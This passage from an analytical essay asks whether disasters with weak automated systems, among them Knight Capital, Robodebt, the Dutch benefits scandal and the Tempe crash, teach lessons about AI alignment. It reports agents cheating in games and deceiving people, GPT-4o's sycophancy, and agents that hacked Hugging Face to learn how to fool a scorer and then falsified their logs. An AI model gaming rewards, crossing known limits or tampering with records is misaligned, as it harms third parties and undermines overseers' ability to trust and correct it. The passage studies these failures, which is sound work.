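Carlsmith's remaining worry is that people will look back at early failures and decide that the systems were not intelligent enough, in which case the remedy would be to build more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist tricking an AI system into helping make a bioweapon, after which the AI companies say the system was too dumb to see through the trick and the answer is a more intelligent one.

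Greater capability would prevent many failures of weak systems. A more capable dosing system, for example, might well notice that a dose was ten times too high for a child. Large harms from weak systems are therefore especially likely to encourage the idea that the solution is to make systems more capable. People go wrong when they extend this idea to systems that understand what their developers want and do something else.

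Recent experiments give the idea some support. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of uses that the instructions already imply. Weak and strong models alike scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Stronger models fell short by less on the hidden tests, apparently because they were better at working out what the tests were meant to check. But even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and a more capable model still gets credit for passing tests.

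Stronger models also get harder jobs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games became harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started cheating tended to continue. A developer could improve a model, see it cheat less on the old tasks, and then give it tasks difficult enough to bring the cheating back.

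How developers make a model more capable may matter too. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison covers one model family and one test, and the review draws no general conclusion about model size and reward hacking.

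The results for deception are just as mixed. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often AI agents deceived people, with and without pressure to do so. More capable models generally deceived less under pressure when using tools, but slightly more when writing code. On long tasks the rates were often close to 100%, so they could not vary much with capability. Models of similar coding ability also differed considerably depending on which company made them. Greater capability reduces some failures, but that doesn't mean it will remove any given one.

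### Will stronger systems have accidents or pursue the wrong aims?

How useful the early lessons are depends heavily on how later systems fail. The deployment practices that prevent accidents with weak systems will carry over well if capable systems mostly fail by making erratic mistakes, but if they mostly fail by persistently pursuing the wrong thing, they may look for ways around those practices.

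Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which way things are going. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, as when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Variance is the inconsistent part, as when its answers are all over the place. They then defined a score, which they call error-incoherence:

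error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The score runs from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when none are. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

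The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their errors became, across all the tasks. When models attempted the same question repeatedly, the longer attempts were also more inconsistent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate. Model size had a less regular effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

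From this, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports results consistent with this view. It studied agents that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task, and found that they tended to drift gradually away from methods that worked. This happened in all 11 families of leading models in the study.

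Hägele and colleagues also tested a remedy, averaging up to 32 answers at a time from o4-mini. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. After an accident with a weak system, engineers might well run several copies and compare them. That safeguard would help with a capable system that errs at random, but not if every copy has the same wrong aim. It is also of little use for irreversible actions, since the first copy to act may already have done the damage.

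### The replies to the "hot mess" result

RobertM soon criticized the paper in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, pointing out that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The incoherence score is also a ratio, so it can be high even when bias and variance are both tiny. RobertM asked why anyone should feel safer about a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and suggested that a deceptive system might look incoherent but friendly while people were measuring it.

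One of the paper's authors replied that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, particularly of superintelligence. Another defended the central finding, arguing that a deceptive system would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. This author also argued that a model whose bad behaviour varies is less dangerous than one that keeps pursuing the same bad goal. The first claim holds only if the test gives the system a reason to reveal its goal, because a system waiting for a chance to pursue that goal would answer the multiple-choice questions honestly.

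*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length, which Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support almost any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more for any model, because of how the questions work.

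The most detailed reply, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026), reanalysed the original data. It showed that for multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

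This can make a model look less coherent merely because it has improved. Imagine ten questions, each asked ten times. A weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and gets the other five right eight times out of ten. Of its 60 wrong answers, 10 are stray, so it scores about 0.17. A stronger model makes only one error, a stray one, so it scores 1.

Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which means the larger models were more consistent.

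The two findings are compatible. Stronger models slip less often, but slips may still make up a larger share of their remaining errors. That share is relevant to predicting what the next failure will look like. It doesn't measure how much damage each kind of failure does, and one consistent pursuit of the wrong aim could do more damage than a thousand slips.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their study. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believed that training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models become more capable, so they want more research on reward hacking. The Hugging Face case, in which according to Greenblatt agents coordinated for days to trick a scoring system, looks much more like reward hacking than like an operator distracted by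 poetry.

Researchers could study such failures by deliberately training models to misbehave, but those models may be poor substitutes. Graham and colleagues asked 16 mainstream models and several altered ones 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions each model took. The mainstream models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A model trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and when asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Its failures may not reveal much about a system that consistently pursues one unintended goal.

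*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests a more direct test for an actual failure. Investigators would rerun the episode and repeat the safety information just before the harmful step. If the model now behaves well, it had probably lost track of that information. They would also rerun the episode with a way for the model to ask for more details. If it asks and then avoids the harm, it had failed to check in the original episode. A model that does the same harm in both reruns probably has something wrong with its values. The author expects such cases to be rare, but they are the ones that would have a high likelihood ratio, provided that the model did not recognise the reruns as a test.

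## What did past disasters with simple automated systems teach?

Official investigators have explained what went wrong in several disasters with simple automated systems. Four are especially useful: a trading firm's losses in 2012, two welfare scandals, and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car in 2018. All four systems were weak, since none could have stopped anyone from switching it off. They could do so much damage because people had connected them to stock markets, family incomes and a moving car.

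### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, received 212 small orders and sent out millions in response. In 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order issued by the SEC, the American securities regulator.

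The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag, an on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. When the market opened, the flag activated Power Peg on that server, and it kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

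Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC blamed Knight's controls. Nobody had to check the technician's work, no program compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than three thousand times the limit.

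Knight paid $12 million and agreed to have an independent consultant review its procedures for releasing software, limiting exposure and responding to incidents. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under the rule Knight had broken, which was adopted in 2010, before the disaster.

Knight had also had its own smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted too narrowly, by preventing only the problem that had occurred.

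Other firms had similar failures after 2012. In August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. The regulator later penalised the bank under the same rule.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any difference from what they had reported as a possible debt.

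This method goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns nothing and receives benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her $26,000 for the year averages out at $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation makes it look as though she hid $1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

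Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to be repaid or written off, according to official report figures cited in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$475 million in compensation. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The official report's estimate of the net cost was about A$565 million, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

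The Robodebt software, unlike Knight's router, did roughly what its designers wanted, and some of them had good reason to know the method was wrong. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Government lawyers had also advised that the method might not be lawful. Officials responded by removing the references to averaging from the proposal, and the commission found that one of them had set out to mislead Cabinet.

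By early 2017, it was clear that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but ministers defended it and attacked its critics in the media. The ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal all failed to stop the scheme, which continued until a court case ended it in November 2019.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, most of them about how the public service treats people, gets legal advice and answers to oversight bodies. On automation, it said people should have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, agencies should explain in plain language how the decisions work, and independent experts should have access to the rules and algorithms. It also called for a public body with the power to audit such decisions.

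Carney tests the reforms by imagining a new scheme that is legal but has all of Robodebt's other faults. The government has largely rebuilt the accountability system, and Carney thinks that individuals again have adequate ways to correct mistakes in their own cases. But the reforms do much less to prevent a faulty scheme or to stop it for everyone once a few people have won their appeals. The workings of such a scheme could also still be secret.

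A related failure was already under way when the commission reported. In 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an automated compliance system had cancelled nearly a thousand jobseekers' benefits between 2022 and 2024, although a 2022 change in the law required officials to consider each person's circumstances first.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents an allowance for childcare, used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. When officials suspected fraud or found an error, even one as small as a missing document, they could demand that parents repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. This affected tens of thousands of families, and many lost their savings or their homes.

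In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in its report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The tax authority had treated whole groups of parents as suspects and applied an all-or-nothing rule to repayments, parliament had passed a harsh law, and the administrative courts had upheld the harsh reading of it for years. The committee wrote much more about these decisions than about the algorithm. Earlier that year, the Dutch data protection authority had found that the risk model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

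The government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021 and promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. It also set up a public register of government algorithms. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could still happen. That same year, the government apologised because the agency that pays student grants had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background when it chose whom to check for fraud. The agency kept using that selection method for more than two years after the resignation.

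### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would move into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

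When the software finally detected the danger, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent unnecessary braking. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency, but the operator was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

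The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It criticised Arizona for weak oversight. Uber put a second operator back in the cars, removed the delay and kept the factory braking on. The NTSB wanted the federal road safety regulator to require a safety assessment from companies before they test on public roads.

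Five years later, in San Francisco, a robotaxi from a different company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, misclassified the type of collision, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The circumstances differed, but the software again misclassified an unusual situation and followed a rule meant for an ordinary one.

### What the inquiries blamed

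| | Deployment | Institutions | The system's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knight Capital** | Old code left on servers; one server missed; no automatic stop | Earlier errors fixed one at a time; no plan for incidents | No fault found |
| **Robodebt** | Human checks removed; known inaccuracy ignored | Legal advice concealed; oversight bodies ineffective | Average income used in place of actual income |
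| **Dutch benefits** | Opaque risk scores used to select parents for checks | All-or-nothing repayments, backed by parliament and the courts | Nationality used as a sign of risk |
| **Tempe** | Emergency braking off; a single, inattentive operator | Poor safety culture; weak state oversight | Fewer false alarms at the cost of slower braking |

Most of the faults are in the first two columns, which supports the claim that the lessons from disasters with weak systems are mainly about deployment hygiene. The institutional faults are partly about hygiene too, since somebody has to require the checks and pay for them. But many of them, such as an official concealing legal advice, would have caused trouble even in a scheme run on paper.

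Most of the faults in the last column came from deliberate design choices. Robodebt's designers chose to average incomes, and Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay. Investigators could find these choices in documents and code, but an alignment failure may leave no document that reveals the unintended aim. The Dutch risk model comes closest to an alignment failure because it learned some of its patterns from data, but officials had chosen to include people's nationality in its inputs.

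These cases show that an organisation can do a lot of harm by pursuing a number that is easy to calculate, such as average income, instead of what that number stands for. Researchers worry about making the same mistake when they choose rewards for training AI. Robodebt is a memorable example, but it doesn't show what a capable system learns when its reward is slightly wrong.

The inquiries were also likely to find faults in deployment and institutions, whatever else was wrong. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it looked for missing controls. The Australian government had asked the royal commission who set up the scheme, how and why, which are questions about people's decisions. None of the four systems could form its own plans, so the lack of alignment lessons should not reassure anyone about more capable systems.

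### A check from a larger set of cases

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of policies, offers a partial check on this reading. It examines 11 governance failures that had official inquiries and records which safeguard each inquiry found had failed. Three were algorithmic scandals: Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon system, faulty accounting software that led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. It labels all three "verification" because officials had treated a computer's output as reliable without an independent audit or a proper appeal.

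A language model that was given only a neutral description of each case picked the same label for all three. It agreed with the inquiries in eight of the 11 cases. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 43% to 90%. The model may also have recognised such famous scandals even without being told the findings.

A bigger problem is that the labels name governance safeguards, such as verification, enforcement and containment, and none stands for a system with the wrong aims. If a future AI system deceived its auditors, the case might well fall under the benchmark's "verification" label too. The classification is therefore good evidence that the three scandals shared a fault, but it can't rule out an alignment failure.

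A single label can also miss the most important part of a case. Independent verification would have helped with Robodebt, but the department had already checked the method in 2014, found that it was nearly always inaccurate, and used it anyway. Similarly, the Boeing 737 MAX can reasonably be described as either a verification failure or an example of weak enforcement, and Le and colleagues use the first label when they compare the case with its official inquiry and the second elsewhere.

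The benchmark also excludes many accidents. Le and colleagues applied their categories to 26 reports from a public database of AI incidents, and 19 did not fit. Those included a self-driving vehicle crash and a welfare algorithm error, which they classed as product harms, not governance failures. Neither Knight nor Tempe is among the 11 cases, so the check covers only half of the table.

### Why hygiene still matters for dangerous systems

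These lessons about basic safety practices still matter for AI, because a limit on what a system can do works the same way whether the system has a bug or a bad aim. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to an automatic stop, the router would have had to stop almost immediately, since the unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million every second that morning. The stop would have worked without anyone identifying Power Peg as the cause.

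The SEC made much the same point when it criticised Knight for never considering controls that would stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why. The need for controls that work whatever the cause is probably the most valuable lesson from the four cases for people who work with more capable AI, since they often can't tell why a model is misbehaving. Limited permissions reduce what a misaligned system can reach, monitoring gives people a chance to notice misbehaviour, and a working shutdown procedure limits how long it can continue. OpenAI relied largely on controls of this kind in its response to the model that got out of its sandbox to post on GitHub.

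The cases also show how such safeguards fail. Uber had a human monitor in the car, but people are bad at watching a system that rarely needs intervention. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day is in a similar position. Knight had the relevant information in 97 emails, but it was no one's job to read them. Its engineers also made things worse by changing code on live servers while diagnosing the problem, which is a good reason to decide in advance when to disconnect a system and to practise doing it.

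Ministers and officials kept Robodebt running for nearly three years after its faults were apparent, even though the software itself could not resist correction. Engineers can't solve this problem alone, because an off switch is of little use if the people who control it benefit from leaving the system on. An AI company that earns billions from a model has a similar reason to explain away its failures, so Robodebt's lesson about who gets to stop a system may be more useful than its lesson about averaging incomes.

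This argument has a limit, because all these safeguards were meant for systems that don't work against them. Suppose three independent checks each miss one accident in ten. Only one accident in a thousand will get past all three. But a system that understands the checks can look for something that all three miss, and then one in a thousand is no longer a reliable estimate. The router at Knight sent its orders openly and a neighbouring system reported the error, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with the logs.

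Hygiene is therefore most valuable against systems that are misaligned but not yet good at evading controls. It also gives researchers more time to study such systems safely. For a system that can defeat its monitors, the old practices are a starting point, and developers would have to test them against deliberate evasion. Companies that can't reliably do simpler tasks, such as copying code to eight servers, are unlikely to manage this.

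### Have the lessons spread?

If lessons about basic safety practices have lasting value, AI developers should be able to learn from past disasters without suffering each kind themselves. The record so far gives only modest reason to hope that they will.

Knight did not even apply the lesson from its own trading desk to its order router. A lesson is more likely to spread within the financial industry because the same regulator supervises every firm. After Knight settled with the SEC, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* to consider whether their own controls were good enough. Its clients had reason to listen because the SEC had just shown that it would enforce the rule.

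Evidence that lessons crossed from one industry to another is harder to find. Within a few years of Knight's losses, the Australian government had removed human checks from its debt calculations and Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. The people who most need a lesson may have no reason to think it applies to them. Nobody would expect a welfare agency, for example, to study an order against a stockbroker.

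Robodebt attracted attention outside the welfare system. APRA, Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, summarised the findings in the two-page *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), including the call for more oversight of automated decisions. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* noted that AI safety advocates had suggested a national body similar to the auditor the commission wanted. These are signs of interest, which is easier to produce than a change in how an organisation runs its systems.

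Australia's employment department, DEWR, had a detailed official account of the Robodebt failure and still took about a year to stop a very similar one of its own. After the Robodebt commission reported in July 2023, the head of DEWR told all staff that the department would carefully consider the lessons, and its executive board agreed on next steps. But an automated system that DEWR was responsible for kept unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' benefits until 2024.

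Countries have not reliably learned from each other's failures either. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal happened in the same years, and the usual checks failed in both countries. Carney, drawing on work by the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, attributes such failures to secrecy about how the systems work, officials' limited interest in examining algorithms, a shortage of legal aid and strong political pressure to be tough on welfare claimants. Since these conditions exist in many countries, a report from one may not be enough to change policy in another.

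Part of the problem may be that similar failures look different on the surface. Le and colleagues used seven types of failure to try to match recent AI cases with older failures in other fields. A method that compared the wording of the descriptions included the right type in its top two guesses 37% of the time, compared with about 29% for two random guesses. A language model that looked at how each failure happened did so 86% of the time. The study covered only 57 cases, which the researchers classified themselves, but it suggests that useful precedents exist and that people could easily overlook them.

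Public alarm sometimes spreads more easily than practical lessons. AI Impacts describes how opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries in the late 1990s, after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither had much to do with the safety of modified crops, but national bans followed and led to a de facto moratorium in the EU. A disaster with a simple automated system could likewise lead to strong restrictions on AI that have little to do with what went wrong.

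Medical research provides a more encouraging precedent. In 1972, the American public learned that researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Two years later, Congress passed a law that led to ethics boards for all research on human subjects at institutions with federal funding. An earlier scandal, in which researchers injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent, had mainly led more hospitals to set up their own committees. Ethics review spread across the field once a general law required it. The royal commission's proposal for a single legal framework for automation in government services takes the same approach, although it would not apply to a stockbroker or a company testing self-driving cars.

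## Which AI failures have revealed something about alignment?

The faults behind Knight Capital's losses, Robodebt and the Tempe crash were mostly in rules and settings that people had written. A system that learns from data can pick up aims that nobody specified, and it may still be weak, since its owner can switch it off or replace it. Such systems are a fairer test of the claim that weak systems teach people only about deployment hygiene. Two kinds have caused large-scale harm or been accused of it: social media feeds that learned to hold people's attention, and a chatbot that learned to please its users.

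### Feeds trained for engagement

Social media companies train ranking systems to predict which posts a user will click on, share or answer, and then show those posts first. An experiment on Twitter provides some of the best evidence that this target differs from what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for people with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. As a side effect of being trained for engagement, the ranking favoured angry posts and attacks on the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked.

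It is harder to show that the ranking causes large harm. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other side did not measurably change. Critics replied that Facebook had made emergency changes to its feed during the study, which may have hidden an effect. The most serious accusation concerns Myanmar, where more than 700,000 Rohingya fled a military campaign in 2017. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's ranking had actively spread hatred against them. But the army also ran covert propaganda accounts, Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and the persecution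 was decades old, so the ranking's share of the blame remains uncertain.

### GPT-4o and the reward for pleasing people

The second case has a much clearer cause. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

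OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked good had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

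A made-up example shows how a modest change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.4, even though nobody has told the model to flatter.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. User approval was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tend to please users.

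The episode fits the definition of an alignment failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and the model was competent at flattering people. OpenAI's hygiene was also poor. With better hygiene, a sycophancy test would have kept the update from the public, but training would still have produced a sycophantic model.

The most serious allegations cover more than that one weekend. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o validated their son's suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over alleged delusions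 and breakdowns. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so his parents' case is about earlier versions of GPT-4o. Rolling back the update could not have fixed any faults in those versions.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users were in distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was then reporting 800 million weekly users, so these groups, which may overlap, were roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The estimates show how many vulnerable people a small change in the model's manner could reach, and that number depends far more on ChatGPT's popularity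 than on its capability. They do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been in distress anyway and some may have got useful help.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change its training, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and said behaviour problems could block a launch even when user data looked good. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, but so many users complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

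Sycophancy had become less common but had not disappeared. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. A developer that trains on approval, or simply wants customers to return, therefore still has an incentive to make its models sycophantic. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the persistence of sycophancy as a sign that developers confine bad behaviour to unusual cases without understanding it. OpenAI did have a plausible account of the cause in this case, but that was not enough to eliminate the behaviour.

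*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had already found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can encourage sycophancy. GPT-4o therefore revealed no new mechanism, but it did show that a fault researchers had described two years earlier could get through a leading developer's whole release process. That is a lesson about alignment from a weak system, although it concerns a fault that anyone could see by talking to the model for a few minutes.

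### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face did much less damage, but the systems behind it were far more capable. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a known flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The test's developers had made some of the tasks impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

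Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and disqualify any that cheated. Hundreds of them attacked another company to look for clues about how to fool this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

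Greenblatt found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours quickly took part. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the test to get information for the others. At least one agent reasoned that the activity was malicious and refused.

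At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, agents wrote that they did this to trick the automated scorer, and they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But human investigators rely on the same records, so tampering could mislead them too. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious tests, and they could not rule out subtler ones they had missed.

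OpenAI's oversight was poor. According to the company's account, which Muncaster summarises, agents had been exchanging messages since May. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July and, while handling it, cleared the message board without knowing it existed. The agents had set up another by 8 July. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran evaluations on a separate system that was not monitored by default. Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not disclose that its models were responsible until 21 July.

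OpenAI attributed the incident to four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last would be hard to discover by testing one agent at a time. But the independent investigation did not cover two questions that are very important for alignment: how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported, METR had asked for inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take months.

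Some security experts took the incident as a lesson about people. Cris Thomas, quoted by Muncaster, pointed out that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. That is true, and a model told to hack into things is more likely to hack into the wrong thing even if alignment is easy. By the likelihood-ratio test, the break-in alone is therefore only moderate evidence that alignment is hard. The agents' reasoning is stronger evidence because it shows that they recognised a limit and crossed it for a score.

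The incident also bears on Kokotajlo's argument that a misaligned system would wait until it could win. These agents did not wait, presumably because a good score on their current test would have no value later. They behaved like the short-sighted systems he allowed for as exceptions, which act early and get caught. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence article by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

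### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

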